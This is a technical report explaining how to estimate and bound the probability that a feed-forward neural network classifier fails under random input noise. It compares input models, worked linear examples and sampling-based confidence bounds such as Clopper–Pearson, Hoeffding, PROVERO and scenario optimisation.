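# Probabilistic robustness estimates for feed-forward neural networks: methods and their reliability

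## What a probabilistic robustness estimate measures

A probabilistic robustness estimate measures how likely a trained neural network is to fail when random noise disturbs its input. Cameras add sensor noise to every picture and file compression rounds pixel values, so a network that labels the clean picture correctly may mislabel the noisy one. Engineers can rarely eliminate this risk, so whoever decides whether to deploy the network needs to know how large the risk is and how far to trust the estimate.

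The networks here are feed-forward, meaning that data pass through the layers from input to output without loops. Convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, are one example.

### The score function and the failure probability

A feed-forward classifier turns an input x, for instance the pixel values of an image, into one number per class, z₁(x), z₂(x) and so on. These numbers are the class scores (also called logits), and the network predicts the class with the highest one. Let c be the right class. The score function is then

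s(x) = max over i ≠ c of [zᵢ(x) − z_c(x)],

the best wrong class's score minus the right class's score. Suppose a picture of a handwritten 7 gets 4.1 for "7", 2.6 for "1" and less for every other digit. Then s = −1.5 and the network is right with some room to spare. If noise shifts the two scores to 3.0 and 3.2, s rises to 0.2 and the network has failed. A tie, s = 0, counts as a failure.

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) use this form in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, and Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) take their definitions from that paper in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*. The two papers differ in one detail, the choice of c. Webb and colleagues use the class that the network predicts on the undisturbed input, whereas Zhang and colleagues use the true label. If the network already misclassifies a picture, the first choice counts repeating the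 same wrong answer under noise as a success, while the second counts nearly every disturbance as a failure. Comparing two published figures therefore requires knowing which c each one uses.

The requirement need not concern class labels. One example in Webb and colleagues is a network that picks one of five steering commands for an unmanned aircraft to avoid a second aircraft. Each safety property has its own function s, with s(x) ≥ 0 exactly when the network violates the property. For a network f with a single numerical output, s can be defined as s(x) = |f(x) − f(x₀)| − t, which is at least zero when the output has moved by t or more from its value at the undisturbed input x₀.

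Now let X be a random input. The probability distribution from which X comes is the input model; write q(x) for its density. The failure probability is

p = P(s(X) ≥ 0) = ∫ 1[s(x) ≥ 0] q(x) dx,

where 1[s(x) ≥ 0] equals one on failing inputs and zero elsewhere, so that the integral adds up all the probability that the input model places on failures. Probabilistic robustness is 1 − p. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, reads this as a long-run frequency, the share of disturbances that leave the output unchanged in an endless series of independent trials.

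So p depends only on the network, the requirement and the input model. Of these, reports most often leave the input model vague, although changing it can reverse a conclusion about robustness. Webb and colleagues took a convolutional network for handwritten digits and trained it further to withstand changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. During this training they tracked p under uniform noise of several widths, using the same networks, digits and requirement for each width. With noise of up to 0.2 per pixel the network kept improving, but with noise of up to 0.3 it improved at first and then began to get worse after about 20 passes through the training data.

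The statement "the failure probability is one in a million" is therefore incomplete without the input model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, point out that earlier work assumes a fixed and known input model, usually Gaussian or uniform, although the assessor rarely knows the real one in practice.

### Other ways to ask about robustness

Formal verification checks whether any failing input exists in a given region. In the version described in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), the verifier must prove that the network predicts the same class for every input within distance ε of the original. If the proof succeeds, p = 0 for every input model that stays inside the region.

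Webb and colleagues object that a single failing input is enough for a network to fail verification, which leaves open how common failures are. A network that fails on half of all disturbances gets the same result as one that fails on one in a trillion. They add that proving the absence of failures takes a lot of computation and, when they wrote, did not scale to many networks in use.

The converse, that p = 0 implies the region contains no failures, is slightly weaker. Class scores normally vary continuously with the input, so a point with s(x) > 0 has a small neighbourhood of failures around it, and p is positive as long as the input model has some density there. But p may be 10⁻⁵⁰, which is far too small for plain sampling to detect. For whole populations of inputs, Wang and colleagues prove that the share of inputs with no failure anywhere in the region never exceeds the average probabilistic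 robustness.

A different measure is the distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example, meaning a disturbed input on which the network fails. Bastani, Ioannou and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, built two statistics on this distance, one for how frequent adversarial examples are and one for how severe. Their frequency statistic counts inputs that have an adversarial example nearby, whereas p measures how often random disturbances of a single input produce one. Webb and colleagues concede that the distance may be more useful against an effective adversary, who searches for a failing input rather than waiting for one to occur by chance.

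### Where the idea came from

The probabilistic version took shape in 2018 and 2019, in several places at once. Webb and colleagues estimated p by a simulation that works its way towards rare failures in stages. Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, calculated limits on the probability from the network's weights. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argued that worst-case definitions ask too much of a network outside hostile settings, because a failure on a wildly improbable input may be acceptable. Their own definition differs from p in that it has no fixed input. It draws a random pair of inputs x and x′ from the real-world distribution and requires that

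P( ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ k‖x′ − x‖, given ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ ) ≥ 1 − ε,

so that nearby inputs nearly always lead to nearby outputs. They described an algorithm for checking this but had not yet tried it on real networks.

Couellan's *Probabilistic Robustness Estimates for Feed-forward Neural Networks* (2021) bounds the probability that a network's output differs from its nominal value by more than a threshold. The bound combines the Cramér–Chernoff method, a classical way to bound the tails of random sums, with estimates of how fast the network's output varies at the training points. An earlier version, *Probabilistic Robustness Estimates for Deep Neural Networks*, covered only dense networks and was tested on three regression datasets. In 2025, Zhao listed 15 papers on evaluation methods, nearly all about image classification. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the first benchmark for training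 methods, includes 229 trained models.

### A linear example with an exact answer

For a real network nobody knows the true p, which makes it hard to see how far a method errs. A linear score function removes the difficulty. Take

s(x) = u·x − τ,

where u is a fixed vector of length 1 and τ is a positive number, and let X be standard Gaussian: every coordinate is independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The undisturbed input sits at the origin, where s = −τ. Failures fill the half of space beyond a flat boundary at distance τ.

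The quantity u·X is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian variables, hence Gaussian itself. Its mean is 0, and its variance is the sum of the squared weights, u₁² + u₂² + …, which equals 1 because u has length 1. The network fails when this one variable reaches τ, so

p = P(u·X ≥ τ) = 1 − Φ(τ) = Φ(−τ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls at or below a given value. The number of coordinates has dropped out. At τ = 4.75 the failure probability is 1.02 × 10⁻⁶, about one in a million.

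| τ | p = Φ(−τ) | Average number of samples per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 × 10⁻² | 44 |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 741 |
| 4 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 32,000 |
| 4.75 | 1.02 × 10⁻⁶ | 983,000 |
| 6 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 billion |

Structural engineers have long used the same relation. *Annex C* of the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS) model code defines a reliability index β = −Φ⁻¹(p), which equals τ in the linear example. *Limit-behavior of a hybrid evolutionary algorithm for the Hasofer-Lind reliability index problem* (2023) defines the Hasofer–Lind version of the index as the shortest distance from the origin to the failure surface, in standard deviations.

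When the boundary is flat, the distance to the nearest failure and the failure probability can each be calculated from the other. When it is curved, the same distance can correspond to a very different probability. Suppose the network fails at every point 4.75 or more from the origin. The nearest failure is as far away as before, but with 3,072 coordinates (a small colour image) a typical Gaussian sample lies about 55 from the origin, so almost every disturbance causes a failure.

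In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested how close image classifiers come to the flat case. For noise with standard deviation σ and failure rate p, the linear formula puts the nearest failure at distance −σΦ⁻¹(p), so a 1% failure rate at σ = 0.1 implies a failure at 0.23. For each test image, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies fail, then used an attack to search for the nearest failure. Most images lay close to the linear prediction, but the fit can be poor for a single image. For one photograph, 0.1% of the noisy copies were classified as "miniature poodle", and the formula puts that boundary at 0.246. An attack found a failure at 0.189, and another attack that could target any wrong class found one at 0.024. Checks at failure rates of 1% or 0.1% also provide little evidence about failure rates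 of one in a million.

### Point estimates, upper confidence bounds and guaranteed intervals

Methods for finding p return different kinds of numbers. Some return a point estimate, which is a single best guess with no guarantee by itself. The simplest point estimate is the share of failures among N random samples. In the linear example with τ = 4.75, 100,000 samples contain no failures in about 90% of runs, so the estimate is zero. In the remaining runs it is at least 10⁻⁵, which is about ten times the true value.

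This report calls an estimate optimistic if it is below the true failure probability. In the extreme case, the estimate is zero, which can happen even with a huge sample. Webb and colleagues studied a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of this network have violations. For 8 of those 172, ten billion plain samples contained no violations, so the estimate was zero.

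An upper confidence bound also comes from random samples, but it lies at or above p with a stated confidence. After 100,000 samples without a failure, the bound at 99% confidence is 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. In the linear example this is about 45 times the true value, but overestimating p is safer than underestimating it. *PRoA* (2022) compares an estimated probability of no failure with the lower limit of a confidence interval for it. *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) uses a hypothesis test, in which a network passes if its estimated failure probability is below a critical level.

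A guaranteed interval gives lower and upper limits on p that are certain to hold, given the input model. Weng and colleagues derive such limits for one wrong class at a time, using the margin by which the right class beats it. This margin has the opposite sign to s. If the margin is positive with probability between γ_L and γ_U, then the probability of failing against that class lies between 1 − γ_U and 1 − γ_L. Adding the upper limits over all wrong classes gives an upper limit on p. A guaranteed interval does not depend on random sampling, but it can be too wide to be useful, as an interval from 0 to 1 would be.

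### Confidence and failure probability

An upper confidence bound involves two probabilities that readers often confuse. In the statement "with 99% confidence, p is at most 4.6 × 10⁻⁵", p is the probability that the network fails under the noise it will meet in use. The 99% confidence refers to the random samples used to compute the bound. If many assessors repeated the whole procedure with new samples, at least 99% of them would obtain a bound at or above p. Raising the confidence to 99.99% makes the bound looser but does not change p.

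Weng and colleagues use the term "confidence", which can mislead, for γ_L, the guaranteed probability that the prediction survives the noise. For one small digit classifier, they report that giving up 0.01% of confidence increases the certified noise radius from 0.027 to 0.044. This means that the prediction may fail on up to one disturbance in 10,000, not that the certificate has a 0.01% chance of being wrong. The certificate itself is certain. For a camera that delivers 30 frames a second with fresh noise in each, that failure rate could mean a failure every five or six minutes.

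A wrong input model can make an estimate wrong even when the estimate comes with high confidence or a guaranteed interval. Suppose that in the linear example the real noise has a standard deviation 10% larger than the assessor assumed. The boundary is then 4.32 standard deviations away instead of 4.75, and the true failure probability is 7.9 × 10⁻⁶. A flawless calculation with the assumed noise gives 1.02 × 10⁻⁶, which is too low by a factor of nearly eight.

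## Choosing the noise and the region around an input

To compute p for an input x₀, an assessor first has to decide how x₀ can change before it reaches the network. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023) gives the example of a car's camera, which uses a higher sensitivity at night and so produces noisier pictures.

Specifying the input model means choosing the type of disturbance, its distribution, its size, and a rule for pixel values that leave the valid range. The linear example, s(x) = u·x − τ with τ = 4.75, shows how much each choice matters. Here it has 784 inputs, one per pixel of a 28 × 28 picture, and pixel values are measured in standard deviations of the noise. The table gives p for two such networks, one that weights all pixels equally (1/28 each) and one that uses a single pixel.

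| Input model | p, equal weights | p, single pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, independent pixels | 1.02 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.02 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Gaussian, correlation of 0.01 between every two pixels | 0.055 | 1.02 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Uniform in a ball, same variance | 8.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Uniform in a box, same variance | 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 |
| Gaussian, independent, doubled standard deviation | 0.0088 | 0.0088 |
| Gaussian, independent, clipped at zero, all-black picture | almost 1 | 1.02 × 10⁻⁶ |

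### Type of disturbance

The simplest disturbance adds an independent random number to every pixel. This suits rounding errors, which Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓₚ and Gaussian noise*, treat as uniform over one rounding step. Sensor errors are often correlated, because a change in temperature or supply voltage can shift many pixels together. For Gaussian noise with covariance matrix Σ, the variance of u·X is uᵀΣu, so

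p = Φ(−τ / √(uᵀΣu)).

With equal weights and a correlation of 0.01, uᵀΣu = 1 + 783 × 0.01 = 8.83. The boundary is then 1.6 standard deviations away and p is 5.5%. Assuming independent pixels would give an estimate about 54,000 times too low. If half of the weights were negative, the shared part of the noise would cancel, and p would drop slightly to 9.0 × 10⁻⁷. So a correlation too weak to notice in a picture can change p greatly, depending on the network's weights.

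Rotation and blur are different again, because a single number, such as the angle, determines the whole disturbance. The input model is then a distribution over that number. Suppose a network fails on every clockwise rotation beyond 9°. If the angle is uniform between −10° and 10°, p is 5%. If it is uniform between −8° and 8°, p is zero. (Certificates against such changes appear in the next section.)

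Ford and colleagues found that training Inception v3, an image classifier, with Gaussian noise made it more robust to some types of disturbance and less robust to others. They compared its error rates with those after ordinary training, averaging over many images and five levels of severity. Noise training cut the error rate under Gaussian noise from 59.7% to 32.5%, but raised it from 40.0% to 46.0% under fog and from 54.8% to 61.0% under reduced contrast.

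The file format of the test images also matters. On the most severe Gaussian noise, the noise-trained network was right 57% of the time when Ford and colleagues added the noise in memory, but 10% of the time on the published noisy images, which are compressed JPEG files. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions. An assessor who simulates the noise but not the compression may be testing a much easier problem than the network will face in use.

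### Distribution and size

In the table, the choice between Gaussian, ball and box noise hardly matters for the network with equal weights, because its score is a sum of 784 small contributions, and such a sum is nearly Gaussian whatever the distribution of each part. The choice matters a great deal for the single-pixel network, because box noise with variance 1 never exceeds √3 ≈ 1.73 and so cannot reach a boundary at 4.75, whereas Gaussian noise has no upper limit.

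A stated size also means different things for a ball and a box. "Noise of up to 0.1" may limit the change in each pixel (a box) or the length of the whole disturbance (a ball). With 784 pixels, typical noise from the box has length 1.6, about 16 times the radius of the ball.

Many estimation methods are designed for standard Gaussian inputs. To apply them to box noise of half-width w, Tit and colleagues draw a standard Gaussian X for each pixel and add w(2Φ(X) − 1) to its value, which makes the added noise uniform. This leaves p unchanged, but a boundary that is flat in pixel values generally becomes curved in terms of X.

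The size of the noise matters most when failures are rare. Tit and colleagues added uniform noise to a correctly classified handwritten digit, using a network with two hidden layers of 200 units. Long simulations gave estimates of p of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ for noise of up to 0.15 per pixel and 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ for noise of up to 0.18. Widening the noise by a fifth multiplied p by about 600 million. The linear Gaussian formula, fitted at 0.15, gives only 7 × 10⁻¹² at 0.18, too low by a factor of about 23,000. An assessor who is unsure of the noise level should therefore repeat the estimate at the largest plausible level rather than extrapolate from a smaller one.

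### Clipping to valid pixel values

Pixel values usually run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and added noise can push them outside this range. Clipping sets such values back to the nearest limit. On a black pixel, this replaces all negative noise with zero, which raises the mean of zero-mean Gaussian noise to about 0.40 standard deviations.

If the whole picture is black and the weights are equal, these means shift the score by 11.2, past the boundary at 4.75, so nearly every disturbance causes a failure. If half of the weights are negative, the shifts cancel, the remaining noise has a smaller variance than without clipping, and p falls below 10⁻¹⁵. Pictures of handwritten digits are fairly close to all black because of their large backgrounds. A sensible rule is to copy the device, which means clipping the noisy inputs if the camera's readings saturate at the limits. Otherwise, the assessor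 tests the network on inputs that it can never receive.

### Why random noise rarely reaches the boundary

In the earlier case of independent Gaussian noise without clipping, the squared length of the noise is a sum of 784 squares, each with mean 1, so the noise typically has length √784 = 28. The boundary is only 4.75 away, yet just one disturbance in a million crosses it.

This is because only the part of the noise along u changes the score, and that part is typically about 1 in size. The rest runs parallel to the boundary. Random noise typically tilts about 2° from parallel, but noise of length 28 must tilt almost 10° to cross the boundary.

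An adversary puts the whole change along u. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale (about 25 of the 255 grey levels) and the weights are equal, a deliberate change of about 4 grey levels per pixel is enough to cause a failure.

Franceschi and colleagues show how general this gap is. They scale up random noise until it changes the label at a chosen rate, such as 1.5% of the time, and divide its size by the distance to the nearest failure. The ratio is of order √d, where d is the number of inputs. Turned round, a deliberate change can be smaller than the random noise by a factor of order 1/√d. The result has three conditions:

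- **A nearly flat boundary.** Near the closest failure, the boundary must fit between two parallel planes, over a region large enough to contain the noise.
- **A fixed failure rate.** The constant in front of √d depends on the rate. For independent Gaussian noise at a rate of 1.02 × 10⁻⁶ and d = 784, their limits put the ratio between 5.3 and 28. The exact value in the linear example is 28/4.75 = 5.9.
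- **A typical direction.** For box noise, the factor is the sum of the absolute weights divided by the length of the weight vector. With equal weights this is √d, but if one pixel decides, it is 1 and the gap disappears. Correlated Gaussian noise has a similar exception, when the noise is concentrated in directions to which the network is unusually sensitive or insensitive. For sparse noise, which changes only a few pixels strongly, the typical ratio is larger, of order √(d ln d).

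They tested the prediction on VGG-19, a convolutional image classifier, with 200 photographs and a failure rate of 1.5%, and it matched the measured robustness well for every shape of noise they tried. It also predicted how coarsely one can round pixel values, and most photographs kept their label with only 3 bits per colour value. The fit was looser for noise confined to nearly white pixels. For pictures with many such pixels, the network sometimes withstood more noise than predicted, possibly because white backgrounds are related to the class. A failure rate of 1.5% is also far above one in a million, and a flat-boundary formula can be badly wrong for rarer failures, as it was for the digit classifier of Tit and colleagues.

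### Networks that withstand noise but not small deliberate changes

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, ask how likely random noise is to reveal a nearby boundary. For noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius r, and a flat boundary at distance a, they prove that

p ≤ ½ (1 − a²/r²)^(d/2).

With a = 4.75, r = 28 and d = 784, the bound is 5.3 × 10⁻⁶, about six times the exact value. With 3,072 inputs and the same a and r, it drops to 1.7 × 10⁻²⁰. The bound declines exponentially because keeping r at 28 while quadrupling the number of inputs halves the noise in each pixel. If the noise per pixel stays the same instead, the length of the whole noise vector doubles and p remains about one in a million, consistent with the earlier result that p does not depend on the number of inputs. Sutton and colleagues urge care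 with noise whose size is fixed per pixel.

They trained small convolutional networks to tell two classes apart and also used two ready-made classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They first looked for the smallest change along the gradient (the direction in which the network's error grows fastest) that altered the prediction. Then they drew 2,000 random disturbances from balls with radii 2, 5 and 10 times the size of that change. The last three columns give the share of attackable images on which at least one of the 2,000 disturbances caused a failure.

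| Test images | Inputs | Open to attack | Noise 2× | Noise 5× | Noise 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 3,072 | 90% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 41% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 53% | 0.09% | 13% | 57% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 77% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 150,528 | 97% | – | – | 1.4% |

These results confirm the gap but do not fit the flat-boundary formula. For CIFAR-10 at 10 times the attack size, a flat boundary would give p of about 10⁻⁸, so 2,000 samples should almost never contain a failure, but they did for 41% of the images. This may be because the attack searched in only one direction and missed a closer failure, or because the boundary curves towards the image. For Fashion MNIST at 10 times the attack size, the formula predicts a failure for nearly every image, but only 57%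 had one.

The theory has an exception when typical inputs lie closer and closer to the boundary as the input dimension grows. Random noise then keeps causing failures at a rate that does not shrink to zero. According to the theory, random tests otherwise miss the weakness because of the margin between the data and the boundary.

Sutton and colleagues found that adding noise during training did little to reduce the share of CIFAR-10 images open to attack, and that strong noise made the networks less accurate. But Ford and colleagues found that Gaussian noise in training moderately improved resistance to attack. The two findings may be compatible because Sutton and colleagues counted every successful attack up to length 5, so an image whose nearest failure moved from a distance of 0.5 to 1 would still count as open to attack.

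### Kůrková's bound for ReLU networks

A flat boundary is a strong assumption for a deep network. *Robustness of Deep ReLU Networks to Misclassification of High-Dimensional Data* (Kůrková, 2026) replaces it with the known structure of networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs its weighted input if that is positive and zero otherwise. She considers a network with a yes-or-no output and n units in total, and noise drawn uniformly from the surface of a sphere of radius r.

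The units divide the space of inputs into cells. Within a cell no unit switches on or off, so the prediction stays the same. Each cell is convex and has at most n flat faces, and a disturbance can change the prediction only by crossing the plane of at least one face. For each plane at distance a or more, the probability of crossing is at most exp(−a²d/(2r²)). Adding these up gives

p ≤ n · exp(−a²d / (2r²)),

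where a is the distance from the input to the nearest face of any cell. The number of layers does not matter, only the total number of units.

The bound is never too low for this noise, but it can be very loose, because a is the distance to the nearest point where any unit switches, even if the prediction stays the same, rather than the distance to the decision boundary. With r = 28 and a network of 784 inputs and 401 units, roughly the size of the digit classifier of Tit and colleagues, the bound is 401 · exp(−a²/2). This falls below 1 only if a exceeds 3.46, and below one in a million only if a exceeds 6.3. With hundreds of units, at least one is likely to switch much closer to the input than that. At a = 1 the bound is 243, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. Kůrková's study is purely theoretical, and she notes that the argument does not extend to convolutional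 networks. The study is useful for explaining why random tests rarely find failures, but not for certifying a particular network.

### A tiny failure probability does not show resistance to an attacker

In the linear example, p is one in a million, but a deliberate change a sixth as long as typical noise still causes a failure. Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to show that something similar holds for every network, whatever the shape of its boundary. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ causes failures with probability p below ½, at least half of all noisy copies of the input lie within a distance of −σΦ⁻¹(p) from a failure.

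This distance is 4.75σ for p = 10⁻⁶ and only 14.9σ for p = 10⁻⁵⁰. With 784 inputs, 14.9σ is about half the length of the noise. The theorem implies that if p is positive, however small, most noisy copies of the input lie within a limited distance of a failure. It does not limit how far the clean input is from one.

A high failure rate in noise is therefore a useful warning. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences already known not to stop attacks, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. A low failure rate is much weaker evidence of safety. Ford and colleagues also describe a digit classifier whose training made it more resistant to small deliberate changes but no more accurate in noise, so the two kinds of robustness can change separately.

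Webb and colleagues concede that failing inputs can lie in a set to which the input model assigns probability zero. This happens when a failure lies just outside the box, or when the input model contains only rotations and the failure requires changing individual pixels. A correct estimate is then zero, but an attacker who is not bound by the input model can still use the failure.

### When chance is the only hazard

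Webb and colleagues reply that in many applications dangerous inputs arise by chance rather than from an adversary, and that p is then the right measure. Electronic noise in a camera is a good example, provided the assessor has measured its size and correlations.

The reply requires that nobody selects disturbances by their effect on the network, and even partial control breaks this condition. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, study an adversary who can choose the noise only within m randomly chosen directions. For a linear classifier, the smallest successful change is then about √(d/m) times the distance to the boundary. In the linear example, control over 23 of the 784 directions is enough to cause a failure with a change no longer than typical random noise. Someone with no control over direction can also cause a failure by resubmitting an input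 with fresh noise, which takes about a million tries on average when p is one in a million.

Pixel noise may also be an unrealistic input model when there is no attacker. Sutton and colleagues point out that adding random noise to an attacked image very rarely restores the right label, whereas earlier studies found that ordinary changes in the surroundings can stop an attack from working. They infer that random noise and natural changes affect image classifiers in quite different ways. A tiny p under independent pixel noise is therefore poor evidence of safety for a camera in fog.

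## Bounding the failure probability with independent random samples

After choosing the input model, an assessor can estimate p by simulation. The simplest version, plain Monte Carlo, has four steps:

1. Draw n disturbed inputs independently from the input model.
2. Run the network on each one and compute its score s(x).
3. Count the failures k.
4. Report k/n as the point estimate of p.

The fraction of n independent random samples that fail equals the failure probability p on average, and its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n), however large the network is. When p is small, the relative error is about 1/√(np), so estimating a p of 10⁻⁶ to within about 10% takes 100 million samples. Showing only that p is below some limit takes far fewer samples.

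### The exact binomial bound

Each sample fails independently with probability p, so k has a binomial distribution. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound, also known as the exact binomial bound, is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have probability δ:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of n, and δ is the allowed error (0.01 for 99% confidence). If the true p is above the bound, the assessor has seen a run of luck that happens with probability below δ.

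With no failures, only the term (1 − p)ⁿ remains, so the bound is

1 − δ^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/δ)/n.

After 10,000 samples without a failure, the upper bound on p is 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence. Showing that p is below 10⁻⁶ at 99% confidence takes about 4.6 million samples without a failure. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, report about 0.003 seconds per sample for large image classifiers on a GPU. At that speed, 4.6 million samples take just under four hours for a single image, and showing that p is below 10⁻⁹ at the same confidence would take about 160 days.

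An assessor can also design the test to allow a few failures. The table shows how many samples are needed to establish p < 10⁻³ at 99% confidence, and how often a network with p = 10⁻⁴ would pass.

| Failures allowed | Samples needed | Chance of passing if p = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,603 | 63% |
| 1 | about 6,640 | 86% |
| 2 | about 8,400 | 95% |
| 5 | about 13,100 | 99.8% |

Allowing no failures requires the fewest samples but rejects more than a third of such networks. The assessor must choose the row before sampling, for reasons explained below.

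The formula also requires n independent samples. If an assessor applies 1,000 noise patterns ten times each to the same picture, the 10,000 results contain only 1,000 independent ones. The correct bound at 95% confidence is then 3.0 × 10⁻³, ten times the bound the formula gives for n = 10,000. Consecutive video frames with slowly changing noise cause a similar problem.

The Clopper–Pearson bound is conservative. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, explains that k can take only n + 1 values, so there are only n + 1 possible bounds, and the error rate can equal δ for at most n + 1 values of p and is lower for all others. Voráček makes the error rate exactly δ by adding a random number W, uniform between 0 and 1. After a clean run, the bound then solves W(1 − p)ⁿ = δ. But whenever W is below δ, the bound is zero,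 which at 99% confidence happens in one clean run out of 100. The ordinary version seems the better choice for a safety case, because a bound of zero is hard to defend and an assessor could be tempted to redraw W.

### Hoeffding's bound

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler upper bound at the same confidence:

p ≤ k/n + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Hoeffding's bound is valid, but for rare failures it needs far more samples than the exact binomial bound. To show with 99% confidence that the failure probability is at most 10⁻³, the exact binomial bound needs 4,603 samples with no failures, and Hoeffding's needs 2.3 million. For 10⁻⁶, they need 4.6 million and 2.3 trillion.

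Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser bound for rare failures because it covers any quantity between 0 and 1, including one that varies as much as a coin toss. A rare failure with probability p has a variance of only about p. When none of n samples fails, the binomial bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but Hoeffding's shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n.

Hoeffding's bound is useful when each sample yields a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. It is also adequate for coarse questions about common events. In one of Voráček's examples, the true probability is 0.5 and the assessor wants to know whether it is above 0.4. With 1,000 samples, the chance of a wrong answer is about 2 × 10⁻⁹.

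### PROVERO's sequential test

A fixed number of samples is wasteful when p is far from the limit. PROVERO, a tool by Baluta and colleagues, instead runs a series of tests and stops as soon as one is conclusive. The user chooses a threshold θ, a tolerance η and an allowed error δ. PROVERO is meant to return "yes" if p ≤ θ and "no" if p > θ + η, in each case with probability at least 1 − δ. There is no guarantee if θ < p ≤ θ + η.

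Each test compares two values θ₁ < θ₂. It draws

N = (√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))² / (θ₂ − θ₁)² · ln(1/δ′)

samples and checks whether the share of failures is above or below a cut-off between θ₁ and θ₂. The further apart the two values are, the fewer samples the test needs. The full procedure is:

1. Test the interval from 0 to θ. If the share of failures is below the cut-off, stop with "yes".
2. Test the interval from θ + η to 1. If the share is above the cut-off, stop with "no".
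3. Otherwise halve both intervals, keeping the ends at θ and θ + η, and repeat with fresh samples. Skip any interval that is no wider than η.
4. When neither interval is wider than η, run one last test between θ and θ + η.

To allow for the repeated testing, PROVERO divides δ by the largest possible number of tests and uses the result as δ′ in each test. For θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and 99% confidence, applying Chernoff's inequality directly (a relative of Hoeffding's that is tighter for rare events) takes over 55 million samples, while PROVERO takes 4,246 if the true p is 0.3.

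A "yes" shows only that p ≤ θ + η, which can be much weaker than p ≤ θ. In some runs on 33 small digit classifiers, Baluta and colleagues used θ = 0.0001 and η = 0.001, so "yes" meant p ≤ 0.0011, a bound eleven times θ. These runs took 80,424 samples on average, and the direct Chernoff method needs 687 times as many.

Most of this saving arises because the Chernoff method uses more samples than necessary. An exact binomial test can give the same two guarantees with 10,550 samples, by passing the network if at most four of them fail. PROVERO's early stopping reduces the number of samples mainly when p is far above the limit.

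For large photograph classifiers with θ = η = 0.001, PROVERO used roughly 640,000 to 750,000 samples and took more than half an hour per image. It does scale to networks that formal verification cannot handle, as the verifier ERAN ran out of time on all five of these classifiers. On the small classifiers, ERAN was inconclusive for more than half of the inputs once the noise exceeded 0.05 per pixel. PROVERO returned an answer in over 95% of the inconclusive cases. But ERAN tries to prove that no failure exists, which is a much stronger claim.

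The guarantee against a wrong "no" is less secure than the one against a wrong "yes". It relies on a version of Chernoff's inequality that holds only for deviations up to the size of the mean, and the early tests use much larger deviations. With θ = 0.0001 and η = 0.001, the first high-side test has about 16 samples, and a single failure among them ends the run with "no". This can reject a good network, but it does not make a wrong "yes" more likely.

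### Scenario optimisation

*Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise* (Anderson and Sojoudi, 2021) uses how close each sample came to failing, while the methods so far use only whether it failed. The paper applies scenario optimisation, which finds the best solution that satisfies a constraint for every sample and then bounds the probability that a new sample breaks the constraint.

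They look for a region of the output space, such as a ball, that contains all n sampled outputs and stays as far as possible from the unsafe outputs. Let m be the number of adjustable values that define the region (for a ball, the coordinates of its centre and its radius). If the optimisation problem is convex and

n ≥ (2/L)(ln(1/δ) + m),

then with confidence 1 − δ a new output falls outside the region with probability at most L. If the region contains no unsafe outputs, p is at most L.

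In the simplest case, a single flat surface bounds the region and the solution is the highest score among the samples, M = max s(xᵢ). For L = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the formula with m = 1 gives 25,026 samples, but a direct argument needs fewer. If a score exceeds t with probability L, then M is at most t only when all n sample scores are, which has probability (1 − L)ⁿ. Making this probability at most δ takes 11,508 samples, the same number as the exact binomial bound gives for a run with no failures.

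So scenario optimisation gives no smaller bound on p in this case, but it adds information about the margin. If M = −5, the assessor knows that scores above −5 are rare, not just failures. The same arithmetic gives tolerance limits, which are ranges that contain most of a network's outputs.

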